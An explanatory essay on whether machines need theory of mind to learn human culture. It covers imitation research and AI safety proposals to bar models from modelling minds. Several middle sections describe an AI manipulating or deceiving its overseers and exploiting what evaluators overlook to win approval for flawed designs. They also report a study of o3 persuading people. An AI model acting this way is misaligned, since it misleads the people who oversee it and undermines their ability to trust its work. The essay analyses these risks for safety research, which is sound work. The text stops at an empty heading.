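# Whether Machines Need to Attribute Mental States in Order to Imitate and Learn from Human Culture

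## What would it mean for a machine to attribute mental states?

Mental-state attribution means representing another agent as having goals, preferences, knowledge or beliefs, and using that representation to predict or interpret its behavior. Psychologists also call it theory of mind, mentalizing or mindreading. People do it routinely, as when they see a woman search through her purse and think that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there. The example comes from the theory-of-mind entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which dates much of the modern interest in the subject to 1978, when David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind.

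Attributing mental states may matter for learning, because people get most of what they know from other people. In *Cultural Learning Redux*, the psychologist Michael Tomasello (2016) argues that human learners understand the people they learn from as agents who pursue goals, and that only this kind of learning lets tools and practices improve over generations. If the same is true of machines, preventing a machine from modelling minds, as some safety proposals recommend, would also prevent it from learning much of human culture. Whether it is true depends first on what a learner takes from the person it watches.

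### What a learner can take from a demonstration

Suppose a small boy watches a woman try to open a jar of olives. She taps the table twice with a spoon, then grips the lid and twists, but her hand slips off and the jar stays shut. She leaves it on the table and goes out, and the boy walks over.

The boy may go there only because something was happening there. *Social Learning in Animals* (Galef, 2006) calls this local enhancement, in which one individual's normal activity draws others' attention to a part of the environment, and they then interact with it. Anything the boy then learns about lids comes from his own fiddling.

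He may instead copy the movement, closing his whole hand over the lid and twisting as she did. That is imitation in the narrow sense that most researchers now use. In *Imitation*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2021) defines it by the form of the movement. Watching the model causes parts of the observer's body to move relative to one another as the model's did. A matching outcome is not enough. If one baboon picks up a stick with a full-hand grip and a second then picks one up with its fingertips, the second has probably not imitated. Experimenters check for imitation with a two-action test, in which they show observers each grip on different occasions and see whether the observers tend to use the one they have just seen.

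Or he may ignore her hands and reproduce the result by whatever means, which is emulation. In this scene there is hardly a result to reproduce, since the lid never came off. A boy who copied only what happened to the jar would leave it shut. If he pries it open with the spoon, he has produced what the woman was trying to produce, and psychologists call that goal emulation. (Or he wanted an olive. Experiments on failed attempts have to rule that sort of thing out.)

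In *Comparing the imitative skills of children and nonhuman apes*, the comparative psychologists Carpenter and Call define these terms by whether an observer copies a demonstration's actions, results or goals. An observer who copies only the action is mimicking, one who copies only the result is emulating, and one who copies all three is engaged in imitative learning. Carpenter and Call later added context as a fourth element, because the same action with the same goal can fail if, for example, the lid of the observer's own box gets stuck.

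Tomasello reserves "imitative learning" for cases in which the child attends to both the actions and the goal behind them. A learner must therefore represent goals in order to learn imitatively, but only because the definition requires it. Heyes defines imitation only in terms of bodies, which leaves open what goes on in the imitator, so "imitation" is the better word for copying only the form of an action.

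The spoon taps, by contrast, do nothing to the jar, and a boy who reproduces them anyway is over-imitating. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers first saw this in three- and four-year-olds with a transparent puzzle box, and later in adults. As Carpenter and Call describe it, a demonstrator pushed a stick into a hole at the top of the box, where a partition kept it from the reward, and then into a hole at the side, which gave access to the reward. When the box was opaque, chimpanzees copied both steps about as much as children do. When it was transparent and the first step was visibly useless, chimpanzees tended to drop that step while children went on copying it, according to *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*. So even humans, who are better than any other species at both copying actions faithfully and seeing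 what they are for, can do one without the other.

So far the woman has paid the boy no attention. If she had turned the jar towards him and slowed her hands down, she might have been teaching. Here too, the definition can settle in advance whether attributing mental states is necessary. *The cultural evolution of teaching* contrasts a mentalistic definition, which requires the teacher to intend to help someone learn, with a functional one that considers only behaviour and its effects. *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy* lists the functional criteria, which come from the biologists Tim Caro and Marc Hauser: a knowledgeable individual changes its behaviour only in the presence of a naive one, does so at a disadvantage to itself or without immediate benefit, and the naive individual learns sooner or better as a result. Ants and meerkats meet these criteria, and we don't need to assume that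 they attribute knowledge to one another.

### Four levels of attribution

"Attributing mental states" covers anything from noticing that a person's hand is moving toward a lid to working out that the person is mistaken. Four levels are enough to distinguish these cases.

| Level | What the learner represents about the other agent | The boy and the jar |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond behaviour, which serves as a cue | He goes where she went, or moves as she moved |
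| 1 | A goal, treated as the outcome an action leads to | He takes the twisting as a way to get the lid off |
| 2 | Goals or preferences that belong to a particular agent | He expects her to want the olives again, though he prefers jam |
| 3 | Beliefs, which may be false | Someone has moved the jar, and he expects her to look where she left it |

Level 0 covers more social learning than it may seem to. *Social learning through associative processes* models local enhancement as a transfer of value. Animals find it rewarding to approach their companions, and objects near a companion gain some of that value, so the animal explores them. Heyes extends this kind of explanation to imitation. A child who repeatedly sees and performs the same movement at the same time (in front of a mirror, or with an adult who copies the child) comes to link the sight of the movement with the command that produces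 it. Seeing a new sequence of familiar movements then triggers the commands in order. If that account is right, a child can copy a dance step without thinking about the dancer's mental states.

Most of the disagreement is about Level 1, because a goal sounds like something in a mind. Csibra and Gergely argue in *Teleological understanding of actions* that it doesn't have to be. They propose that infants judge whether a movement is the most efficient way to reach an end state, given the obstacles. If a shape on a screen jumps over a barrier and stops beside another shape, getting to the other shape explains the jump. Without the barrier, the jump would make no sense as a means to that end. An observer with this rule can predict that the shape will go straight once the barrier is gone, infer a barrier that is out of sight, and work out the goal of a failed action. When a hand twists a lid and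 slips, for example, the twisting makes sense as a way to get the lid off, but not as a way to make the hand slip. These inferences require only present and possible states of the world, not what the agent thinks. Infants apply the rule to boxes and balls as well as to people, though perhaps more easily to agents they know.

The same authors caution that evidence of an infant understanding an action in this way does not show whether the infant does so by attributing mental states. They also think the efficiency rule helps with learning. Countless actions could serve a given goal (a friend could start making coffee by planting a coffee bush), and a given action could serve many goals, so an observer needs some further assumption to infer one from the other. Csibra and Gergely (2007), in *'Obsessed with goals'*, conclude that associations between actions and effects, and simulation of the action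 in the observer's own motor system, both work well for predicting familiar actions, but that learning new means and the functions of new tools requires reasoning about efficiency.

At level 2, the observer attributes the goal to a particular person. The goal carries over from one occasion to the next, and it can differ from other people's goals and from the observer's own. Of the tasks Henry Wellman and David Liu gave to preschool children, the easiest was understanding that two people can want different things. A shopping site that keeps a separate estimate of each customer's tastes works at level 2 in a limited way.

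Knowledge and ignorance fall somewhere between levels 2 and 3. To predict that the woman will not react to something behind her back, it may be enough to register that it was outside her field of view. Perner, Priewasser and Roessler (2018), in *The practical other*, point out that an observer can treat this as a fact about where things happened, without understanding what seeing or knowing is. Monkeys and apes can do this, according to the encyclopedia, but it remains doubtful whether they understand false beliefs.

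### The false-belief task

The usual test for level 3 is a question about a short story. Jill puts a toy in a drawer and leaves. While she is away, someone moves the toy to a cupboard. Where will Jill look for it when she comes back?

The story includes a mistake because an observer who consults the world and one who consults Jill's belief give different answers only when her belief is false. Csibra and Gergely suspect that even adults normally reason from the facts, without considering mental states, unless they have grounds to think that the other person sees things differently. When Jill is wrong, the observer has to ask what action would be efficient in the world as she believes it to be.

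Children below about four consistently give the wrong answer, that Jill will look in the cupboard. Perner and colleagues interpret this error as a sign that these children explain actions by facts alone, so they think Jill has reason to look in the cupboard because the toy is there. Children everywhere move from consistently wrong to consistently right answers, typically in the preschool years. Some researchers, including Csibra and Gergely, think experiments with babies show that belief attribution starts in infancy. According to the encyclopedia, however, the findings are contradictory, and most researchers still place the start of theory of mind in the preschool years.

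The test has a further weakness for machines, because a program that has processed many retellings of Jill's story can answer "the drawer" from familiarity with the text. Its answers are better evidence that it attributes mental states when the tester changes the story so that the familiar answer is wrong, for instance by letting Jill watch the move through a window.

### Three readings of "needed"

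The claim that a machine needs to attribute mental states could be a claim of strict necessity, meaning that a machine cannot learn the skill without attribution, however many demonstrations it sees. A single learner shown to acquire the skill without attributing mental states would refute this claim, but it is hard to show that a learner does no attributing. Children are a partial test case. According to Carpenter and Call's review, infants selectively copy actions, results and goals by 12 months, years before they pass the standard false-belief task. If that task measures belief attribution properly, early copying does not require level 3, but this argument fails if the researchers who find belief attribution in infants are right. In either case, the evidence does not show whether copying requires level 1.

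A weaker claim is that attributing mental states gives a machine an advantage. The machine could learn without it, but more slowly, from more examples, or with worse results when the jar is a different shape. A machine that learns without attribution would not refute this claim. The useful evidence is a comparison between two learners that see the same demonstrations and differ only in whether they can attribute mental states. An ablation, which disables one part of a system to see which abilities suffer, can provide that comparison if the damage is confined to that part. If the machine also gets worse at arithmetic, the ablation has probably damaged something more general.

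The remaining possibility is that attribution emerges without anyone building it in. A learner that gets good enough at predicting people may come to attribute mental states to them, because what people want and believe is a large part of what makes them predictable. Evidence for this has to come from examining the internals of trained systems. If this is right, it should worry anyone who hopes to keep machines from modelling minds, since they could learn to do so even if designers left the ability out.

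Advantage and emergence can both be true, and the answer may depend on the level and on what is being learned. For example, a machine might need to attribute goals to learn how to use a new tool from a clumsy demonstrator, but gain nothing from attributing beliefs.

### Explicit and implicit attribution

Some systems attribute mental states explicitly. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) describes the beliefs-desires-intentions architecture, which can store and use the beliefs, desires and intentions of the entities it encounters. In such a system, a programmer could open the entry for the woman in the kitchen and read that she wants the jar open and believes it is on the table. A language model also attributes mental states explicitly when it writes "she thinks the jar is still on the table" before it answers, although the written reasoning may not match the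 computation that produced the answer.

A trained network may attribute beliefs implicitly, through a variable that functions as a record of someone's belief although no one designed or labelled it as one. Two checks help to distinguish such a variable from a coincidence. Suppose a woman leaves a jar on a table and someone moves it while she is away. First, the variable's value should follow what she has seen, so it should stay at "table" after the jar is moved. Second, if an experimenter changes the value directly, the network's prediction of where she will look should change too. The second check is needed because the network might contain the information without using it. Behavioural tests alone cannot show that a variable passes either check.

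Attributing mental states also differs from having them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is the strategy of predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player can take this stance towards a program ("it wants to protect its queen") even if the program attributes no mental states to anyone. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of philosophical accounts, systems like language agents (programs built around a language model) can have beliefs and desires. Even if that is correct, they might not represent the beliefs and desires of the people they learn from. Conversely, a machine could keep an accurate record of people's beliefs without having any beliefs itself.

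### Some terms from reinforcement learning

Many machines that learn from demonstrators come from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. For example, a robot learning to open jars might get 1 when the lid comes off and 0 the rest of the time. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. Its value function estimates the total future reward that follows from a situation or an action. The robot gets no reward for a half-unscrewed lid, but that situation has a higher value than a tight lid.

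A model-free learner learns directly which actions are rewarded and repeats them. A model-based learner learns how the world responds to its actions, such as that turning a lid left loosens it, and plans by predicting the consequences before it acts. The model is of the environment, and a robot can have an excellent one without any notion of a mind. But if the robot works in the woman's kitchen, she is part of its environment, and knowing where she last saw the olives helps it predict which cupboard she will open next.

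## What would a machine lose if it were barred from modelling minds?

A robot that knows where the woman last saw her olives can bring her the right jar, but it could also use that knowledge to hide the jar where she won't look. Because of this risk, some AI safety researchers have proposed exclusion, a design choice that keeps a machine from modelling minds, or from modelling them beyond a set level of detail.

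### The behaviorist genie

In AI safety, a genie is an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user, one after another. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a genie whose designers prevent it from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such a genie could still understand objects and technology extremely well, which might be enough for very valuable work.

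Arbital lists several dangers of an AI with an advanced understanding of minds. The AI could deceive or manipulate its programmers. It could simulate a person in such detail that the simulation suffers, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls mind crime. It could also improve itself more easily, and it could start to reason about distant hostile superintelligences.

*corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* explains that last danger. It is a list of principles for building a limited AI in a hurry, which Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing for a fiction project when he published *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*. An AI that takes seriously the possibility that hostile aliens are running it in a box might change its output to suit them. Yudkowsky's "behaviorism" principle therefore forbids the AI to model other minds in enough detail to predict them accurately. An accurate model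 of a mind that breaks the safety rules has to break them too, and something inside that model could leak into the rest of the system.

Such a genie would be hard to build. One design would detect any problem that might lead it to model a mind and pass that problem to an approved model. It would need a reliable way to tell when it is modelling a person, or anything that people partly affect. In a kitchen, people affect nearly everything. The jar, for example, is on the table because the woman put it there. A simpler design has fixed, known algorithms and little capacity for modelling humans, and human monitors approve each new subject it may think about. But the monitors could not keep up if it asked to model something new about humans every second.

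Arbital also considers an exception for the programmers, in which the genie might model some of their intentions more fully, though not well enough to manipulate them. It would then attribute goals to particular people, which is level 2 attribution, so a ban on modelling minds need not mean treating people as moving objects.

### Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave a more detailed argument for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their term "human models" covers more than mental-state attribution. It includes a network that only predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome, even if the network represents nothing about their beliefs.

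Their main example is an AI that designs the mass transit system for a new city. The engineers are not sure the AI is safe, so they first run it in isolation on data from a fake city, then on data from more outlandish ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and metrics in their favour. Should the engineers go ahead with the real city?

Kumar and Garrabrant think the answer depends on whether the AI models humans. The engineers want a good design, but they can check only whether it looks good. If the AI knows about trains and cities but nothing about engineers, a design that looks good probably is good. An AI that also models the engineers can win their approval by exploiting what they overlook, and designs that merely look good may be easier to find than good ones.

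Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of the approved designs are good. If the AI learns what the engineers tend to miss, and 80% of its bad designs are approved, only about 53% of the approved designs are good, even though the engineers are as careful as before.

Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for a test from past tests instead of the material. They admit that leaving out human models does not remove the problem, because engineers who keep rejecting odd designs and debugging the AI are also selecting for designs that fool them. But this selection is weaker because it acts only between versions, whereas an AI with a human model can adjust to its judges while it searches for a design.

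Bugs are also worse in a system that knows what people want. If a programmer accidentally flips the sign of the objective, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but an AI meant to satisfy human preferences will work to frustrate those preferences. Others could extort even an AI with the right values by threatening what it cares about. An AI that misbehaves for any reason can use a psychological model to predict which mistakes its overseers will make. Kumar and Garrabrant conclude that a system that models people accurately is close in design to one that manipulates them.

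Their other two arguments rest on the chance that a model of a person will resemble a person. The model might suffer, which would be mind crime. It might also act as an agent with its own goals inside the larger system, though they think human models increase this risk only slightly.

These arguments support different restrictions. Limiting how detailed a model of a mind can be might prevent mind crime, because a rough model of someone's tastes is unlikely to feel pain. The same limit would help less in the transit audit, where the AI could exploit even a crude predictor of approval.

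### The costs that its advocates concede

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that an AI without human models is hard to put to good use. Even if it could prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom, people would still have to work out how to use those abilities to bring about a future they want, without help from a machine that models their values.

They also doubt that designers can keep human information out completely. A transit system is for people, so a description of the task already contains facts about them. Even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever designed it.

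Another difficulty is that people leave things out when they state a task. A woman who asks a robot to open a jar doesn't add that she wants the glass intact. A robot that models her mind can work out what she left out, but it is hard to see how one that doesn't could do so unless someone specifies everything in advance.

Finally, modelling humans may be the best way to perform well. Developers may want an AI to reproduce some human ways of thinking, and it may acquire information about human preferences in the process. Kumar and Garrabrant do not consider their case for avoiding human models decisive. They mainly want more engineering research on safe systems that don't use them.

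Arbital calls the limits on the genie "a very severe restriction", since they rule out obvious ways for it to learn what its users want. An anonymous commenter on the entry would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of efficacy for the sake of safety, and doubts that it would make the AI much safer. The commenter argues that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble anyway.

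### Does exclusion rule out human oversight?

About two years after the 2019 essay, Garrabrant debated the use of human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. By then, his main reason for avoiding human models was that they make a system harder to oversee. He thought overseers might, with enough work, learn to distinguish a system reasoning about physics from one reasoning about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that does so to manipulate them.

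One difficulty with such a bar is that oversight itself can teach a system about people. Shah first argued that how much a system needs to know about humans depends mostly on its task. An AI that solves physics problems needs to know little, whoever trains it, while one that sells products needs to know a lot. Garrabrant replied that the kind of feedback matters too. Overseers who grade only results, such as whether a predicted protein shape matches the measured one, reveal little about themselves, but grading the reasoning as well reveals what people consider good reasoning. Shah agreed for physics, guessing that grading the reasoning might give the system ten times as much information about humans, though he made up the number. He thought it would make almost no difference for sales and marketing.

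Exclusion therefore lets people check a machine's results but not give much feedback on its reasoning. This reduces safety, because a system that learns to reason without such feedback may do so in ways that people cannot follow. Garrabrant thought this risk was different in kind from the risk of manipulation, and wanted research on reducing both. Shah thought the approach with human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work. He also doubted that exclusion would last in a system far more capable than people, because if it pursued goals and resources, it would have a reason to learn about humans and could do so quickly. Garrabrant did not want to rely on exclusion forever either, but hoped it could get people through an early stage.

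Shah and Garrabrant disagreed in large part because Shah was fairly optimistic about how well people could oversee an AI that understands them, and Garrabrant was not.

### Manipulation without a good model of the target

The case for barring machines from modelling minds assumes that a machine needs a good model of people to manipulate them. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this assumption in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

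In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target lacks four of the nine facts about the proposals' effects. If the persuader reveals none of them, the target chooses a proposal the persuader doesn't want, and revealing all four leads the target to choose the other unwanted one. To win reliably, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts, which depend on what the target knows and values. The persuader can see this information in one condition but has to ask for it in the other.

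Moore and colleagues first had o3 and humans try to persuade a bot that answered questions truthfully but changed its choice only when new facts gave it a reason to. When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, and humans succeeded 29% of the time. When they were visible, o3 succeeded 65% of the time and humans 22%. The model could use information about a mind but was bad at finding it out. In the hidden condition, it asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

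The results changed when people played the target, with values assigned by the experimenters. In the hidden condition, o3 now succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. In a third experiment, where the targets kept their own values, o3 again did better than human persuaders, and its lead was statistically significant in the conditions where persuaders could see information about the target. People may respond to rhetoric that did not affect the bot, and they may volunteer information that the bot gave only when asked.

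This makes it less likely that limiting a machine's ability to model minds would prevent manipulation, but doesn't rule it out. Nobody had barred o3 from modelling minds, and it may have failed with the bot because it plans badly over several turns. The experiment with assigned values also excluded 182 of 413 trials because the target's first choice did not fit those values. Still, o3 was bad at finding out a simple bot's preferences but good at changing people's choices, so a designer who limits the first ability cannot assume that the second is limited too.

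Other recent work names similar dangers without recommending a ban. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) lists deceptive manipulation, unwarranted anthropomorphism and intrusions on privacy as risks of theory of mind in AI, and recommends studying the ability to reduce those risks. In *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Aoshima (2025) proposes measuring theory of mind as part of safety testing, to help determine whether a model's deceptive behaviour is intentional. Aoshima found that reading comprehension had improved more than theory of mind across a series of open-weight models.

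*AI and World Models* (2026) recommends giving an AI a theory of the user's mind so that it can predict what the user will think of its answers and notice, for example, when the user is in a dangerous state of mind. It also warns that such a theory would be unreliable, since the AI will often have little evidence about the user. The *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether theory of mind in AI is desirable at all, and whether a machine could have its benefits without the rest of human cognition.

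### The objection from cultural learning

The costs so far mostly concern what people could do with a machine that knows little about them. A further objection concerns what the machine itself could learn:

1. Cultural learning, dialogue and goal-directed imitation work by representing the mental states of others.
2. No other way of learning from people does as well.
3. Most human knowledge reaches people by these means.
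4. Therefore, exclusion cuts a machine off from most human knowledge.

The argument as a whole is a reconstruction from work on how children learn or how to build machines that learn better. That work was not about barring machines from modelling minds.

Tomasello argues for premise 1 as it applies to cultural learning and imitation. Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, extend it to teaching. When a teacher who claims to know all about a complicated toy shows children only that a red button makes it light up, they tend to conclude that the toy does nothing else, and they explore it less than if someone had interrupted the teacher partway through. The demonstration is the same in both cases, but according to Gweon and colleagues, a helpful teacher who knew of other functions would have shown them if not interrupted. On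 dialogue, *Intelligent behavior depends on the ecological niche* (2021) follows Tomasello in pointing out that infants guess other people's goals and offer help before they have mastered language, and suggests that understanding language requires a grasp of joint goals.

All of that evidence is about people, so the argument applies to machines only if premise 2 holds. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021), which is about machines that set their own goals and learn from teachers, comes closest to that premise. It argues that social inference requires teacher and learner to reason about each other's beliefs and intentions, and that this inference makes teaching more efficient. Gweon and colleagues call such reasoning a key prerequisite for powerful social learning, but they also ask when machines need it. The claim that nothing else does as well is a reconstruction, and it is the easiest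 premise to doubt. A machine can read far more than any person can in a lifetime, and the extra examples might make up for weaker inference.

Premise 3 is also a reconstruction, from the view that people inherit most of their skills and knowledge. The premise is plausible, but it is about how people acquire knowledge. A recipe may exist only because generations of cooks understood one another, but that would not show that a machine must model a cook to follow the recipe.

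What the argument shows depends on what it means for a machine to "need" to attribute mental states. If it means strict necessity, the conclusion follows in full, but a single counterexample would refute premise 2.

If attributing mental states is helpful but not necessary, designers could choose to do without it, and how much a machine lost would depend on its task. An AI that predicts how proteins fold might lose almost nothing, while a kitchen robot that learns from one clumsy demonstration might be useless.

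If the ability to attribute mental states emerges by itself as a machine learns from human culture, the machine would keep that culture, but its designers would fail to exclude the ability. To exclude it, they would have to withhold the culture or remove the ability afterwards.

### Four ways to exclude

The objection also depends on how designers stop a machine from modelling minds. The easiest way is to leave out any component made for that purpose, such as a store of other agents' beliefs, desires and intentions. The machine need not lose much, because it can still learn to track beliefs implicitly, but for the same reason this method may exclude very little. Language models could answer false-belief questions without any such component, although, as Moore and colleagues note, slight changes to the stories often led them to answer wrongly.

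A cap on the class of permitted models, as in the behaviorist genie, is more demanding. The objection has force only if learning from people requires models that the cap excludes. Suppose a robot can learn to open jars by attributing a goal to a woman who is struggling with a lid. A rule that lets it attribute goals but not beliefs would then do little to limit what it learns in the kitchen. The rule might limit it more in conversation, if the robot cannot tell what she means without knowing what she believes.

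Designers could instead train the machine on data without people in it. Kumar and Garrabrant suggest that an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual world is much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. Such a machine would lose human culture because its data would contain none, and this would be true even if attributing mental states did not help it learn. Agents trained without human data might still develop skills and pass them on to one another, but those skills would not be human culture.

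Information about people is also hard to keep out of the data. In *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, Paul Christiano considers hiding such information so that an AI will answer questions honestly instead of predicting what a human would say. He expects some of it to leak, because the things people make reflect how they think. Even a jar lid provides evidence about the size and strength of a human hand. He is also uneasy about any safety method that relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly sophisticated system.

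Checking that the machine has not learned these facts is also difficult. One could train a second system to extract facts about people from the first. But if the second system already has such facts, or can learn them for itself, its success doesn't show that the first system had learned them. If the second system has too little time or computing power to learn them, the first may be able to hide them from it.

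The remaining option is to let a machine learn from human culture and then remove its ability to model minds. The objection that it would lack cultural knowledge would no longer apply, but removal might damage other abilities or stop the machine from learning more from people. Designers would also have to remove the right ability, since a model can deny that a chatbot has a mind and still keep track of where Jill thinks her toy is. According to *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026), safety training makes language models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves and to chatbots, but undoing its effects leaves their theory-of-mind scores practically unchanged.

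## Does human culture depend on reading minds?

*Cultural Learning* (Tomasello, Kruger and Ratner, 1993) makes the fullest case that people learn culture by representing other minds. It tries to explain why human practices improve over generations while those of other animals apparently do not. Simple hammers eventually led to steam-driven pile drivers because each generation copied the tools it found, improved them a little and passed on the improved versions, a process called the ratchet effect. Tomasello and colleagues argue that this process depends on faithful copying, and that humans copy faithfully because they try to see a situation as the person they are learning from sees it.

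Tomasello and colleagues define cultural learning to include only learning of this kind. A young chimpanzee that follows its mother to a termite mound and then finds out for itself what a stick can do has learned socially but not culturally. They concede that cultural learning in this strict sense is probably only a small minority of what children learn, but they think it is crucial for language and for many of the skills that adults teach on purpose. This concession weakens the objection to exclusion a little, because the objection relies on the assumption that people acquire most human knowledge by representing minds.

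### Learning through another person

Imitative learning, in which the child copies an action together with its goal, comes first, at about nine months. Tomasello and colleagues argue that a child who sees an adult stab food with a fork cannot tell whether the stabbing matters, or whether scooping would do as well, without some idea of what the adult is trying to do. The child must therefore see people as intentional agents, who perceive things and pursue goals. At the same age, babies start to look where adults look and to check an adult's face when something unfamiliar appears. They don't do this with dolls or chairs. All of this requires attributing mental states at level 1 or 2, but not attributing beliefs.

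Instructed learning follows at about four. In this kind of learning, the child takes in an instruction and later uses it to direct its own behaviour. Much adult teaching does not lead to this. If a father lays a jigsaw piece next to its gap, the child still discovers the fit for itself. A two-year-old who reaches for an electrical socket, shouts "No!" and pulls back is probably reacting to past punishment rather than obeying its own instruction. In experiments by the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria, two- and three-year-olds often ignored what they had just told themselves to do. Children began to control their behaviour by talking to themselves from about their fourth or fifth birthday.

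Children also begin to pass the false-belief task at around four. Tomasello and colleagues think the two abilities have the same basis, because a child who follows an instruction in this sense must compare the teacher's understanding of the task with its own. This comparison requires level 3, at which the child represents beliefs.

Children begin to learn collaboratively at six or seven. Suppose two children both think that pouring water into a thinner beaker changes the amount. One notices that the water stands higher and the other that the beaker is narrower, and by arguing they work out that the amount is the same. Such pairs reach the right answer far more often than children working alone. Each child has to consider what the other thinks of their ideas, a step beyond level 3. But collaboration mostly creates new knowledge, and a machine could learn that knowledge without helping to create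 it.

In his 2016 revision, *Cultural Learning Redux*, Tomasello keeps the three kinds of cultural learning but gives more weight to conformity. He argues that children copy even useless steps, partly to belong to their group. They learn from teaching how their world works in general as well as facts about the case in front of them, and they create rules with others about how people should do things. A child who taps the table with a spoon because people here open jars that way does not have to decide what the taps are for, but does need some grasp of what the group expects. The revised account therefore relies less on understanding one person's intentions and more on shared norms.

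### The evidence from autistic children and chimpanzees

The match in ages is weak evidence by itself, because children change in many other ways between nine months and six years. Tomasello and colleagues therefore looked at learners whose understanding of other people develops differently.

They described autistic children as having difficulty taking other people's perspectives and as showing little or no cultural learning. Their best evidence was that two research teams had found more advanced language in autistic children who were better at sharing attention with an adult. This fits the theory, but conversation may also draw a child into sharing attention. The general description has not held up well, since many autistic people talk, read and follow the customs around them, and some autistic adults do as well as anyone else on standard tests of mindreading.

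In one experiment, chimpanzees raised among humans reproduced both the method and the result of unfamiliar actions about as well as two-year-old children. Chimpanzees without that upbringing rarely did. Tomasello and colleagues think the human-raised chimpanzees became imitators because people constantly shared attention with them, which taught them to see others as intentional agents. But the same people also encouraged and rewarded copying, so the chimpanzees may have learned to copy from that training alone.

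In a commentary printed with the article, the primatologist Kim Bard criticized it for a double standard. She argued that human parents imitate and correct their babies from birth, yet researchers call the babies' learning spontaneous and attribute chimpanzees' learning to training. She also cited chimpanzees in the Taï Forest that took complementary roles when hunting, which she considered collaborative learning.

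Later work has weakened the link between faithful copying and the ratchet. Caldwell, Schillinger and colleagues (2012), in *End State Copying by Humans (Homo sapiens)*, review an experiment in which chimpanzees learned either to lift or to slide a door. Each technique passed intact along its own chain of chimpanzees, one with four learners and the other with five. If chimpanzees can copy this well and still have no clear case of cumulative culture, poor copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

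In a note to the 1993 article, Tomasello and colleagues also mention a way to acquire cultural skills without understanding intentions. A learner can mimic an action blindly and find out what it is good for from other people's reactions. They do not count this as cultural learning, but the learner still acquires the skill. A machine that copies first and then learns by trial and error would do much the same.

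### Do children learn mindreading from other people?

Cecilia Heyes gives general learning processes a much larger role. In her view, human babies inherit minds only subtly different from those of other animals. They attend closely to faces, grow up among unusually tolerant adults, and can learn and remember more. These differences allow them to develop imitation, language and mindreading by interacting with other people.

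Culture can also improve things that nobody understands. When people wanted a new canoe, they copied an old one, and the old ones still available were those that had not sunk or fallen apart. Designs got better even if no builder knew why or knew what earlier builders had been thinking.

In 2014, Heyes and the neuroscientist Chris Frith compared mindreading to reading print. Writing is only five or six thousand years old, too recent for humans to have evolved an instinct for it, yet readers have a brain area that specializes in written words. A specialized brain area is therefore poor evidence that a skill is innate. Just as adults start children on easy words, mothers talk to infants about wants and feelings before they mention beliefs. They also explain behaviour, for instance by telling a child that a boy is smiling because he is happy, and happy because he is playing with the puppy. Children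 who hear more such talk tend to become better at attributing mental states. (Perhaps mothers also say more about minds to children who are already interested.)

If Heyes and Frith are right, mindreading depends on culture rather than the reverse, because it is a skill that culture passes on, like literacy. Children would then have to learn a good deal from other people before they could read minds, since they cannot learn mindreading by a method that already requires it.

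Strickland and Jacob's reply, *Why reading minds is not like reading words*, starts from the same point but draws the opposite conclusion. They argue that a pupil learns from a teacher's words or gestures only if the pupil recognizes that the teacher intends to convey something. Cultural learning therefore depends on mindreading, so mindreading cannot depend on cultural learning. They add that children need years of explicit, laborious training to learn to read, but get no such training in attributing desires and beliefs. No one has found a culture whose healthy adults lack this ability.

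Heyes answered that she was more optimistic that learners could learn from teaching, and even learn language from it, before they begin mindreading. She described her account as a bootstrapping story, which looks circular at first glance. The cognitive scientist Dan Sperber, who took Jacob's side, thought the gap was too wide for bootstrapping. Representing Leila's belief that the cat is on the mat requires the ability to represent representations, and he had never seen an account of how a creature without that ability could learn it. He compared the idea to teaching an animal that sees in black and white to see colours.

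Frith agrees with Heyes only in part. Heyes thinks that infants who seem to read minds are relying on general processes. Frith thinks they have a fast, automatic kind of mindreading that predicts what people will do from moment to moment. In Frith's view, culture shapes a separate, explicit kind that people use to explain and justify actions. For example, Japanese children pass verbal false-belief tests later than Western children, but show no such delay when they only have to point to what someone will do. If Frith is right, some mindreading could come before cultural learning and support it.

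Jacob's argument works only if all the cultural learning that leads to mindreading already requires mindreading. A child might associate the word "happy" with smiling faces, learn some regularities about what happy people do, and only later come to treat happiness as a state of mind. Jacob doubts this because he thinks a child must infer the hidden cause of behaviour even to recognize an emotion. Neither side has traced a child's progress closely enough to settle the question.

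If Jacob is right, a machine barred from modelling minds could not learn from communication at all. If Heyes and Frith are right, it could start learning without mindreading, but it might then learn mindreading from human conversation, which is full of the explanations that teach children to read minds.

### Signals from the teacher

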